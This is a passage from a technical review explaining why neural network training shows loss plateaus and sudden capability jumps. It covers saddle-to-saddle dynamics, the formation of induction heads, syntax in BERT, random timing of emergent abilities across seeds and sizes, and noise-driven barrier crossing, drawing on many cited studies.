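With the larger initial weights, each rise begins almost as soon as the one before it ends, and the loss curve has hardly any flat stretches after the first. With the smaller initial weights, there are gaps of 5 and 10 units of time between the rises. Small initial weights therefore matter even more for the series than for a single escape, because they separate the steps.

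During the first of those gaps, the strongest mode has almost no error left, and the products for the other two are still too small to produce much gradient. The network is near a saddle, where it has the best solution that one mode allows but the loss would fall if a second mode grew.

The formula assumes that the modes are separate from the start, but in a randomly initialised network every hidden neuron contains a little of each. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) proves that small initial weights make the modes separate by themselves. If all the weights start at about size *ε*, then by the time the weights along the strongest mode have grown to about 1, the weights along the next mode are only about *ε*^(1 − *s*₂/*s*₁). For *ε* = 0.001 and a second mode half as strong as the first, the weights along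 the second mode are about 0.03 at that point. If the second mode is 90% as strong, they are about 0.5, and the two modes are learned more or less together.

### How a wide network acts like a narrow one

Zhang and colleagues wanted an explanation that covers nonlinear networks as well as linear ones. They treat a layer as a sum of contributions from interchangeable units. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer, a kernel (a small filter that slides across the input) in a convolutional layer, or a head in an attention layer. The effective width is the number of units needed to compute the network's current function, which may be far fewer than the network has.

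If two neurons have exactly the same incoming and outgoing weights, they compute the same thing and get the same gradient, so they stay identical under exact gradient descent. The weight settings where the two neurons match form an invariant manifold, a surface that training can't leave once it gets there. Each such constraint lowers the network's effective width by one, so a network with 100 neurons and 99 constraints can compute only what a single neuron can.

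Some architectures have further ways for a unit to be redundant, and these determine what increases from one plateau to the next.

| Architecture | A unit adds no width if its weights are | What increases at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear networks, including convolutional ones | a linear combination of other units' weights | rank, or number of kernels needed |
| ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs | a positive multiple of another unit's weights | number of kinks in the function, or number of kernels |
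| Quadratic networks and linear self-attention (attention without the softmax) | all zero | number of active neurons or heads |

The saddles come from the solutions of smaller networks. If a one-neuron network is trained to its optimum and then given a second neuron whose weights are all zero, it still computes the same function. The old neuron has no gradient because it was already at its optimum. The new one has none because the gradient of its incoming weights is multiplied by its outgoing weight, and vice versa, and both are zero. So the one-neuron solution is a fixed point of the two-neuron network, even though two neurons could do better. Under mild conditions it is a saddle. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that every fixed point of a narrow network reappears in all wider networks of the same architecture. Their work extends a 2000 paper by Fukumizu and Amari, who found such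 embedded points in two-layer networks.

Each step of the series begins with the weights near a saddle with effective width *h*. A small push in a suitable direction breaks one constraint and moves them onto a manifold with effective width *h* + 1. They then travel along this manifold to a fixed point, which is usually another saddle in the full network. This repeats until the network has enough effective units to fit the data.

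Zhang and colleagues prove that such paths exist for a broad class of architectures, including deep ones. This proof doesn't establish that gradient descent follows those paths from a random start. They address that question only for two-layer networks, partly with heuristic arguments.

### Why the units or modes take turns

The effective width increases by one at a time only if one component grows much faster than the others. In linear networks, this component is the strongest mode in the data. All the units align with it together, so their weights become nearly proportional and the network has approximately rank 1.

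In quadratic networks and linear self-attention, the random initialization determines which unit or attention head learns first. Each unit's contribution is a product of three factors, as in the three-weight model, so a unit that is ahead increases its relative lead. The simplest equation with this property is d*v*/d*t* = *v*². If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at *t* = 99, when the second is still at 0.08. With exponential growth, the second would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1. If both start ten times smaller, the second is only at 0.009 when the first reaches 1. One unit therefore becomes useful while the rest are still close to zero, and the next-fastest follows later.

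These two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues checked in small simulations with three modes:

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | little effect | shorter plateaus |
| All modes equally strong | only the first plateau remains | plateaus get shorter but don't disappear |
| Larger random initial weights | shorter plateaus | shorter plateaus |

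More heads speed up learning because, with more random draws, the largest initial values lie closer together, so the leading heads grow at more similar times. This complicates one of the tests of blind search from the parity experiments, in which a speed-up from extra width was treated as a sign of many searches running in parallel. Extra width also speeds up learning in linear self-attention, where every head follows a smooth gradient without any random search.

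### How much depends on small initial weights

Training goes through the whole series of plateaus and drops only if the weights start near an invariant manifold with too few effective units to solve the task, and the escape from each saddle follows a manifold with only slightly more effective units. Small random weights meet the first condition because they are close to zero, where the effective width is zero. Large random weights are almost never near such a manifold, so the loss falls smoothly. At intermediate sizes the plateaus are less pronounced, but the network still learns simpler solutions before more complex ones.

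Plateaus can occur even when the weights don't start near a saddle. Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network large initial weights of low rank, plus a small perturbation. The loss immediately fell exponentially, then reached a plateau, and the later drops were S-shaped. They had not seen this pattern reported before. In the vector model, too, a plateau can follow a steep start.

The second condition can fail even for tanh, a common smooth activation function. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so at first the neurons of a tanh network align as they would in a linear one. As the weights grow, the neurons' inputs reach the curved part of tanh. Neurons with proportional weights then no longer have proportional outputs, and nothing keeps them on the manifold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. So even tiny initial weights don't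 guarantee that a neural network will go through the series.

### How long the first plateau lasts

Tanh networks do still have to leave the saddle at zero, and Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long that takes. They consider deep networks with smooth activation functions and a single output, trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on squared error. The first *r* layers start with weights of size *ε* and the remaining layers with weights of ordinary size. As *ε* shrinks, the time to escape grows in proportion to

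- 1/Γ for *r* = 1,
- log(1/*ε*)/Γ for *r* = 2,
- *ε*^(−(*r* − 2))/Γ for *r* ≥ 3.

Here Γ is the length of the vector obtained by averaging the target times the input over the data. It measures how much of the target a linear function could fit.

The wait depends on *ε* as it does in the product models, except that the number of small layers replaces the number of factors. If *ε* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the wait gets 1.5 times longer with two small layers, 10 times longer with three and 100 times longer with four. The total number of layers and the width change only the constant multiplier, so a very deep network with one small layer escapes quickly. Predicting a plateau therefore requires knowing how many layers start small, not only that the initialisation is "small".

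The proof also establishes amplification by a feedback loop in a deep nonlinear network, at least for the first escape. The first layer's gain along the useful direction grows in proportion to the overlap between the network's output and the target, and a larger gain makes the overlap grow faster. In linear networks, the small layers grow at matching rates because the difference between their squared weights never changes. With a smooth nonlinearity this is only approximately true, and most of the proof shows that the error stays negligible until the escape.

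The formula closely matches the experiments. Rawal and DeWeese fixed its unknown constant from a single condition and predicted the remaining ones, including networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The formula also held for ordinary gradient descent in small random batches. In a comparison across teacher networks, predictions from Γ were off by less than 1% on average. Predictions that added up the strengths of the target's components were off by 49%, because components can partly cancel each other in Γ, which lengthens the wait.

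The theory requires Γ to be above zero, but in sparse parity Γ is exactly zero because no single bit correlates with the label. The theory therefore doesn't cover the best-studied example of hidden progress. It also doesn't produce a series of escapes when the network has a single output, because Γ then comes from one vector and all the components of the target begin to grow together along its direction. Several escapes would need several outputs, or some nonlinear process after the first escape, when the small layers have grown and the approximation no longer applies.

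### Where the proofs stop

Mathematicians have followed training from saddle to saddle for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear networks on special data, but they have only partial results for deep nonlinear networks. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study saddles where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They prove that weights that start close enough to such a saddle stay near it for a long time, during which the small weights settle into a fixed direction without growing much. The direction in which the network leaves the saddle is therefore set while the loss is still flat.

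Kumar and Haupt could only observe what happens after the weights leave the saddle. In their runs, the weights approached another saddle of the same kind, and most of the inactive neurons stayed inactive on the way. They describe the full course of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. They also built a training algorithm on the idea, which adds neurons in chosen directions and retrains the enlarged network each time. It is encouraging that such an algorithm can learn, but it imposes the sequence that ordinary training was supposed to produce on its own.

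Nobody knows whether the embedded saddles are the only ones. If they were, the network at every plateau would be computing something a narrower network could compute. Zhang and colleagues leave this open and add that particular datasets might create additional saddles. It is also unclear which layer of a transformer would gain the extra unit.

More recently, Kumar (2026; a different Kumar) proved in *Awakening of the Buddha* that a network's features can improve greatly during a plateau, before its output makes use of them. The paper considers two-layer ReLU networks that learn a target depending on only a few directions in the input. To measure what the hidden layer has learned, Kumar freezes it partway through training and fits the best possible output layer, within fixed limits on its weights. For certain targets and suitably small initial weights, the hidden layer learns all the relevant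 directions while the loss stays close to its initial value of 1. At that point, the error with a refitted output layer is more than 0.399 lower than at initialisation.

In one accompanying experiment, the average score over 50 random starts for how well the network had found the relevant directions rose from 0.03 to 0.99 within 200 updates. The average refitted error fell from 0.83 to 0.46, while the training loss stayed near 1. The theorem does not cover the target used in that experiment, so the effect probably occurs more widely than has been proved.

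The theorem guarantees only a tiny drop in loss after the plateau, at a time that may depend on the run. For the simplest target, a cubic function of one direction, Kumar's formula gives a decrease of less than a ten-millionth of the initial loss. The theorem fixes the interval of flat loss before the random initial weights are drawn, and the loss need not start to fall substantially when that interval ends. The experiments show larger drops, but the proof covers the hidden progress much better than the sudden gain after it. Kumar discloses that generative AI helped with the proofs, and nobody has formally verified them.

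### Many steps can make a smooth curve

Large language models mostly have smooth loss curves, but their training could still consist of many plateaus and drops. A sum of many S-curves with different midpoints can be smooth, as with the full-rank target in the vector model.

Michaud and colleagues developed this idea into the quantisation model, in which a language model's ability consists of many separate skills, or quanta, learned in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the *k*-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to *k*^(−(*α* + 1)), and learning a skill reduces the loss by the same amount each time it is needed. The loss remaining after the first *n* skills is then proportional to *n*^(−*α*), a power law like those found in real models. The next skill removes about *α*/*n* of that loss. With *α* = 0.5, that is 5% for the 10th skill and 0.05% for the 1,000th,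 so only the first few steps would be visible in a plot.

However, the smooth curve doesn't show whether the individual skills were learned suddenly. Suppose the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. The total loss then falls as *t*^(−*α*/(*α* + 1)) whether each skill is learned all at once or gradually, with its own loss decaying exponentially from the first step.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to store more features than the networks had dimensions. During training, the fraction of a dimension that a network devoted to a feature jumped from one level to another, and the loss dropped when it did. The researchers conjectured that smooth loss curves in larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

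### The Domino effect

Skills can also be learned in sequence because they compete. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two separate parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only once it had finished learning the common one. The rarer task took only about twice as long as the common one, although its gradient was ten times weaker. They call this the Domino effect, and also found it when one task was built out of others.

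One explanation for the delay in learning the rare skill uses a model in which each skill is a separate direction in weight space and the error along that direction is quadratic. Such a skill has no saddle and no interacting parts, so by itself it would be learned fastest at the start. The delay comes from the optimiser. SignGD moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. While the common skill has the larger gradient, it determines nearly all the signs, and the rare skill's gradient has little effect on the update. Once the common skill is learned, its gradient vanishes and the rare skill's gradient determines the signs.

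A simplified version of their model explains the doubling. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the unlearned parts of the two skills and *p*₁ and *p*₂ their frequencies. Each skill gets a share of a fixed learning speed *η*:

d*u*ᵢ/d*t* = −*η* *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / (*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂).

Adding the two equations shows that *u*₁ + *u*₂ falls at the constant rate *η*. Learning both skills therefore takes twice as long as learning one, whatever their frequencies. If one skill is much more common than the other, nearly all of the first half of that time is spent learning the common one.

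Competition between skills is an alternative to valley-finding and amplification. The rare skill speeds up because its competitor disappears, while its own growth only makes its gradient smaller, so this mechanism doesn't fit even the broad reading. How much competition explains is less certain. In the model, the effect was robust with SignGD but not with plain gradient descent or Adam, and the original parity experiment used Adam. With many skills, the effect seemed to hold only when frequencies fell off steeply, and only for the first few skills. Parity tasks also have plateaus of their own, so amplification and competition may both have contributed to the original result.

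### Looking for breakthroughs inside a smooth loss

Splitting up the total loss should reveal any small jumps hidden in it. The simplest way is to plot the loss for each example separately and group examples with similar curves. But a single example may depend on several skills learned at different times, in which case its curve also combines several jumps. Michaud and colleagues ran into this problem with individual tokens.

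*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) splits the loss by example and by direction in weight space. Its method, POLCA, finds the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at each of a set of saved checkpoints, and later discards those along which the average loss didn't fall over the run. To estimate how much of an example's change in loss came from movement along a direction, POLCA multiplies the example's gradient along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it, with a correction for curvature. Adding up these estimates over training gives one curve per example and direction, and a clustering program groups the curves with similar shapes.

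Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small language model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by their position in the answer, because the model learned the positions at different times. It didn't reveal the skill of carrying, or adding a 1 from the column to the right, but grouping the POLCA curves did. They also report interpretable groups in a model trained on English text.

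The carrying result is good evidence that a loss curve can hide structure, since the method had no labels for carrying. It is weaker evidence that the hidden changes are sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if that point comes after the total loss has flattened. Nearly every curve has such a point, so a skill that improved slowly over half the run could also count as a hidden breakthrough. With thousands of examples and many directions, some curves will also look steep by chance.

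If a visible drop counts as support for the account and a smooth curve counts as many drops too small to see, no loss curve could count against it. Testing the account requires choosing a skill in advance, comparing how long performance on it took to rise with how long it stayed flat, and checking that improvement on random groups of examples doesn't look equally sudden. Even a positive result would support only step-by-step learning in general, which competition between skills can also produce.

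Separating those causes requires measuring the gradient. If a skill's parts amplify one another, the gradient along the skill's direction should grow as the weights move in that direction, before the loss drops. If the skill was delayed until the model had learned a competing one, its gradient should be large from the start and only shrink. POLCA already computes the gradient along each direction at every checkpoint, so researchers could use it to run this comparison on a language model.

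## What happens inside transformers before a capability appears

The toy models predict that the parts of a solution grow while the loss is still flat, and that each part speeds up the others. Researchers can test the first prediction in a transformer by measuring its attention at successive checkpoints, and the second by supplying one finished part of a circuit and checking whether the rest develops sooner.

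### Attention and the induction head

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds to each vector. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the more of the earlier position's value the head copies.

The two-head induction circuit has to record each token's predecessor, match that record and copy the token where it is stored. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Brook" and later "Ada" again. At "Brook", the earlier head has recorded that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head reads from "Brook" and makes "Brook" more likely as the next token.

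Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, whatever their size, induction heads formed during a short window early in training. To measure how well a model used its context, the researchers compared its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Most of the improvement on this measure came in the same window, when the training loss also showed a bump. When they changed the architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads formed, the improvement shifted too.

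In small models, removing the induction heads after training greatly reduced the use of context. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence as strong and causal for small models with only attention layers. For large models, they say the evidence that these heads account for most of the use of context is mainly correlational. Their results also don't show what delays the formation of the heads, because two jumps that happen together may have a common cause.

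### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied the delay in transformers with two attention layers. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give the label that had followed it. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the network couldn't memorise them. It soon learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau at that level, accuracy rose to 99.99%.

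The researchers then used a method they call clamping. From the first step of training, they replaced the output of one part of the circuit with the correct output and let the network learn the rest.

| Supplied from the start | Loss curve while the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 updates |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
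| Everything the first layer does | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 updates |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 updates |
| First layer and copying | Close to exponential decay |
| First layer and matching | Exponential decay |

With the first layer supplied, the network still has to learn matching and copying, and its loss still plateaus. Supplying either matching or copying as well more or less removes the plateau, so each is slow to learn mainly while the other is missing. Similarly, in the three-weight model, the third weight is learned without a plateau if the other two are fixed at their targets. Singh and colleagues designed the experiment around a version of that model with vectors in place of numbers.

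Perfect attention to the previous token barely helped, even though researchers often use that pattern to track the formation of induction heads. A quantity can therefore be a good indicator of progress without limiting it.

Clamping also explained why some datasets delay the full circuit. Adding more kinds of characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more possible labels made only copying much harder.

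This is the most direct evidence for amplification in a transformer, though it comes from a small network and an artificial task. The experiment shows that supplying perfect parts makes the others form faster. In an ordinary run, however, all the parts are weak for most of the plateau, and the experiment doesn't measure how much weak parts speed up the others.

### Syntax in BERT

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Chen and colleagues trained it from three random starts and measured how well its attention heads specialised in linking words to their grammatical neighbours, such as a verb to its object. They call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. To test grammatical ability, they gave the model pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and checked which it rated as more likely.

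In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention structure appeared at the start of this drop and soon levelled off. Grammatical ability improved sharply only after that, while the loss was still falling. The drop lasted about half as long as all the training before it, so it was less abrupt than the sudden changes in toy models.

To find out whether the grammar depended on the attention structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatical neighbours. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

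| Attention structure | Loss on hidden words | Grammar score | Score on general language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Using a penalty to suppress the structure throughout training removed the jump in grammatical ability, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it is necessary for handling complex grammar. That seems too strong for grammar in general, because the score fell only to 0.67, while guessing would give 0.5. The penalty also made the model worse at everything else, perhaps because a word's grammatical neighbours are often its most informative ones. Among runs with different random starts, those with more of the structure were not better at grammar.

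When the attention structure was suppressed, the loss had an earlier drop at about step 6,000. Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as the network learning a different strategy, which the attention structure normally crowds out. Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, although the advantage faded in longer runs. If the suppression continued well past step 6,000, the structure never made its usual jump, so either strategy can block the other if the network learns it first.

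The BERT study is good evidence that an internal change can precede an ability and contribute to it. It is weaker evidence that the two amplify each other, because it doesn't show that better grammar strengthens the attention structure.

### Repetition and collapse during the plateau

The moving-sum model in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* has one layer and one attention head. Given 16 numbers, it is trained to output the first, then the sum of each adjacent pair modulo 17. Every update uses 256 new examples, so memorising them doesn't help. Softmax can produce very small gradients, but the attention head doesn't use it, so softmax can't be what causes the plateau.

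By the time the loss flattens, a model trained to compute moving sums has learned the easiest part of the task, copying the first number. A model trained to add numbers of up to four digits similarly learns the final carry first. The moving-sum model quickly starts repeating itself on the remaining outputs, and after about 50 updates, roughly 80% of its outputs are the same as the next one. Its internal vectors at different output positions also become almost parallel, with an average cosine of about 0.95, so the model barely distinguishes one position from another. Neither the repetition nor the similarity between vectors is present at the start of training.

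Repetition seems to be an easy default for the model. The loss had no noticeable plateau when the correct answer was a single number repeated. Even when neighbouring outputs in the training data were never the same, the model used only a few different numbers during the plateau.

The share of attention on the correct positions grew from near 0 to about 0.8 over the whole run. It grew noticeably between updates 50 and 150, while the loss was barely falling. To test whether this growth mattered, the researchers multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant. A factor of 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau and kept the average cosine below about 0.6. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 prolonged both the plateau and the repetition.

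In another experiment, a new model received the final embeddings and attention weights of a trained one and learned the rest, which removed the plateau. Supplying the final weights of the MLP, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, made little difference.

In the simplest product model, any finished factor shortens the wait for the others, so the model doesn't predict this asymmetry. One possible reason for it is that a finished MLP works only with the internal vectors it was trained on, so the attention head has to find one specific solution when normally many would do. Singh and colleagues similarly found that fixing weights at their final values wasn't enough, so they clamped activations instead. Another possibility is that attention has its own plateau, because it multiplies several matrices together. The paper doesn't establish why attention is slow to learn.

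Large language models have the same symptoms. In Pythia models (a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints) of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average cosine rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, another open model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600. These checkpoints come from the beginning of training, so they don't show that a similar collapse precedes the later jumps on particular tasks.

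### Random timing in language models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for those later jumps in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. They tested four abilities: copying a string of numbers, completing a word that appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They counted an ability as present from the first checkpoint where the model's most likely next token was correct.

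On the copying task, all ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned the task at very different points in training. In one run with 410 million parameters, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 between two neighbouring checkpoints.

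To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took each head's attention pattern from the first successful checkpoint and inserted it, one head at a time, into the checkpoint before it. Inserting the 16 patterns with the largest effects together recovered most of the improvement. In the copying task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right attention patterns but didn't yet produce them.

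The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so this comparison covers only the end of the period before the capability appeared. The attention patterns may have been growing for tens of thousands of steps before that. A plot of probability wouldn't reveal this growth, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand still looks like zero. The study shows that attention was the last thing missing, but not that the attention patterns formed suddenly.

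Most of the tests also used a single prompt. The researchers found that different prompts for the same task can start to work at different times within one run, so some of the scatter between runs may come from the choice of prompt. Chen and colleagues averaged over many sentences, which could help explain why BERT's timing was so regular, although they had only three runs.

### Is attention learned by search?

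Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks with a known ideal attention pattern. One task had 16 input bits and 16 output bits, and each output depended on the parity of three inputs. The total loss fell in steps as the network learned one output at a time. At one of these drops, two attention heads quickly switched from attending broadly to concentrating on the relevant bits. The order and timing of the drops varied between random seeds.

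Another task used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their immediate neighbours. Plateaus lasted longer on longer rows, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps for every row length. The same kind of bias removed the plateaus in the parity task.

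They suggest that each attention head searches independently for the right pattern, so more heads give more chances of finding it. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the same experiments, compares heads to lottery tickets. As evidence, it notes that the parity task is hardest when about half the inputs are relevant, which is also when the number of possible patterns is largest.

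The number of patterns can't be the whole explanation. With 32 bits, the networks learned almost no cases within 10,000 steps except those where one bit or all 32 mattered. But there are 496 ways to choose 2 bits from 32, fewer than the 560 ways to choose 3 from 16, a case the networks did learn. More heads consistently helped, but this need not be due to random search, because more heads also shorten the plateaus in linear self-attention, which doesn't involve it.

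### How a gradual change can look like a threshold

Most plots of ability against model size show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models at each size and found that the results often formed two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. If larger models succeed more often, a gradual rise in the odds of success can look like a threshold when only one run per size is plotted.

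Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the share of successful runs rises steadily with size:

| Model size | Successful runs | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% | 5% |
| 4 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 8 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 16 | 75% | 69% | 90% |
| 32 | 90% | 82% | 90% |

The average rises smoothly, but the most common score jumps between sizes 4 and 8. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 46% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, and the jump could come at any size. In most of the other possible plots, at least one larger model does worse than a smaller one.

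Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. They did 200 training runs at each model size. As the models grew, the share of runs with accuracy above 20% mostly rose gradually, while the most common accuracy jumped.

A real threshold also existed at a much smaller size. None of the smallest models could handle the longer numbers, but a group of successful runs appeared once models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. Model size therefore limited what a network could learn and, above that limit, affected how likely it was to learn it. A plot with one run per size would mix up the two effects.

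Training larger models from scratch many times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, randomised their last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model always scored around chance or above. The two groups also differed in their loss on the questions, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create the split. But the groups differed mainly in whether a model gave its answers in the required format, which is a modest capability. Randomising two layers of a trained model is also only a rough substitute for training from scratch.

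A run can fail for two reasons that look the same at the end of training. It may still be on a plateau, in which case more training would help. The share of runs that succeed is then the share whose plateau ended before training did, so anything that shortens the typical plateau raises it. Or the network may have settled on a different solution. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. Most of the larger models applied the correct grammatical rule to new sentences, while others consistently applied a simpler rule based on word order. More training might not change those models.

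### Does random timing conflict with amplification?

When a process amplifies small differences, its outcome depends on them, so it can be hard to predict when a capability will appear. How much the timing varies depends on how many parts have to grow together.

Suppose all the weights in the two-weight and three-weight models start at the same value, the absolute value of a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01. The 90th percentile of this starting value is 13 times the 10th. Across that range, the time to the halfway point with two weights ranges only from about 4 to 7 units, because it depends on the logarithm of the starting value. With three weights, it ranges from about 60 to 800 units, because it is roughly inversely proportional to the starting value.

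The number of candidate heads matters as well. Suppose that each head has three parts that follow the three-weight model, each head has its own random starting value, and the plateau ends when the first head gets halfway:

| Number of heads | Median wait | Middle 80% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 60 to 800 |
| 8 | 58 | 40 to 87 |
| 128 | 36 | 30 to 42 |

With more heads, the wait is shorter and more predictable, although nothing random happens after the first step. This matches Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably. The model is much too simple to predict actual times. It ignores differences between the parts of a head and interactions between heads.

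Singh and colleagues have some direct evidence that starting weights matter. They trained their network repeatedly from the same initial weights, each time with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on. Every head learned the task, but at different times, most likely because some heads' initial weights were closer to a useful solution. The head that learned fastest by itself also became the strongest in the full network, but the order of the others changed. One head was the second to develop in the full network but among the slowest by itself, so a head's starting weights don't fully determine when it will develop.

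The blog post also attributes the timing in Pythia models to their initial weights rather than to chance at each training step. That is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Baherwani and colleagues compared runs with different seeds, but didn't report repeated runs from the same initial weights with the data in a different order. When Barak and colleagues ran that test in their parity experiments, they found that the initial weights largely determined the wait. Ten runs per model size are also too few to tell from the spread of waiting times whether success was about equally likely at every step, as in a blind search, or became more likely during training.

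## Gradient noise, barrier crossing and optimiser instability

If a capability is equally likely to appear at every step of a plateau, its timing depends on chance, and the main source of randomness during training is gradient noise. The theory of barrier crossing in physics predicts that more noise should end the plateau sooner. The optimiser can also cause a jump that doesn't depend on chance, if its steps are too large for the loss surface or if someone changes the learning rate partway through the run.

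### Waiting to cross a barrier

At a local minimum, unlike at a saddle, the loss rises in every direction. Gradient descent with small, exact steps stays there, even if a much better solution lies beyond the surrounding ridge. Small random batches introduce errors into the gradient estimates, so the weights jitter around the minimum. Occasionally, several errors in the same direction carry the weights over the ridge, and the loss then falls quickly.

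The average time this takes is the exit time. According to Kramers's formula, which comes from the physics of chemical reactions, it grows in proportion to

e^(Δ*L*/*T*),

where Δ*L* is the height of the barrier and *T* is the strength of the noise. In training, *T* is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, because larger steps magnify the errors and larger batches average them out.

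*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) simulated a particle with two resting places and a barrier of 0.25 between them. The particle crosses quickly, but only after a long wait. For this landscape, the formula gives an average wait of about 290 time units at *T* = 0.06 and 18,500 at *T* = 0.03, so halving the noise makes the wait 64 times longer.

If a network behaved like this particle, its loss would plateau for a long time and then drop suddenly, with no hidden progress during the plateau. The length of the plateau would vary a lot from run to run, as in a blind search. The networks that Barak and colleagues trained on parity tasks didn't behave this way, but networks trained on other tasks might.

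Unlike the particle's noise, real gradient noise varies in strength with direction and with where the weights are. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which the exit time follows a power law in the learning rate instead of an exponential. Farid adds that the weights may cross the barrier in a single jump if very large errors are common enough. According to Farid, nobody has measured which law holds when developers train language models. More noise shortens the wait in the standard versions of the theory, but probably only up to a point. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that stronger noise also weakens the relative influence of the gradient and can push the weights towards higher loss.

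Barrier crossing does happen in at least one small network. Ersoy and Wiesner (*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026) trained a three-layer linear network with 170 weights to learn two patterns, with a penalty on large weights. The three-weight model shows where the barrier comes from. Near zero, the benefit of fitting the target is proportional to *abc*, while the penalty is proportional to *a*² + *b*² + *c*². If the weights are small enough, the penalty always outweighs the benefit, which turns zero from a saddle into a local minimum. With only two weights, the benefit *ab* is of the same order as the penalty, and no barrier forms.

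Ersoy and Wiesner made the penalty so strong that the network lost the weaker pattern. They then reduced it enough that learning both patterns would give a lower total loss than learning only the stronger one. The network still kept only the stronger pattern for about 5,500 passes through the data, then suddenly learned the weaker one. A network that had lost both patterns needed more than 10,000 passes to recover them, one after the other.

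To test Kramers's formula, they averaged 50 runs at each of five learning rates spanning a tenfold range. The logarithm of the waiting time was nearly linear in the batch size divided by the learning rate, with an *R*² of 0.991. This supports the formula, but less strongly than it seems to, because a waiting time inversely proportional to the learning rate, as for any steady movement, would give an *R*² of 0.91 at the same five values. The slope also implied a barrier about 50 times higher than the lowest one on the loss surface, a discrepancy they attribute to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

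The main weakness is that they had to put the network in the trap. When it started from random weights with the same penalty, it learned both patterns in about 10 passes. The experiment therefore shows that barrier crossing can cause a sudden gain, but not that ordinary training gets stuck behind barriers. They argue that the result extends to nonlinear networks because these have similar transitions when the penalty changes, but they don't demonstrate an escape in a nonlinear network.

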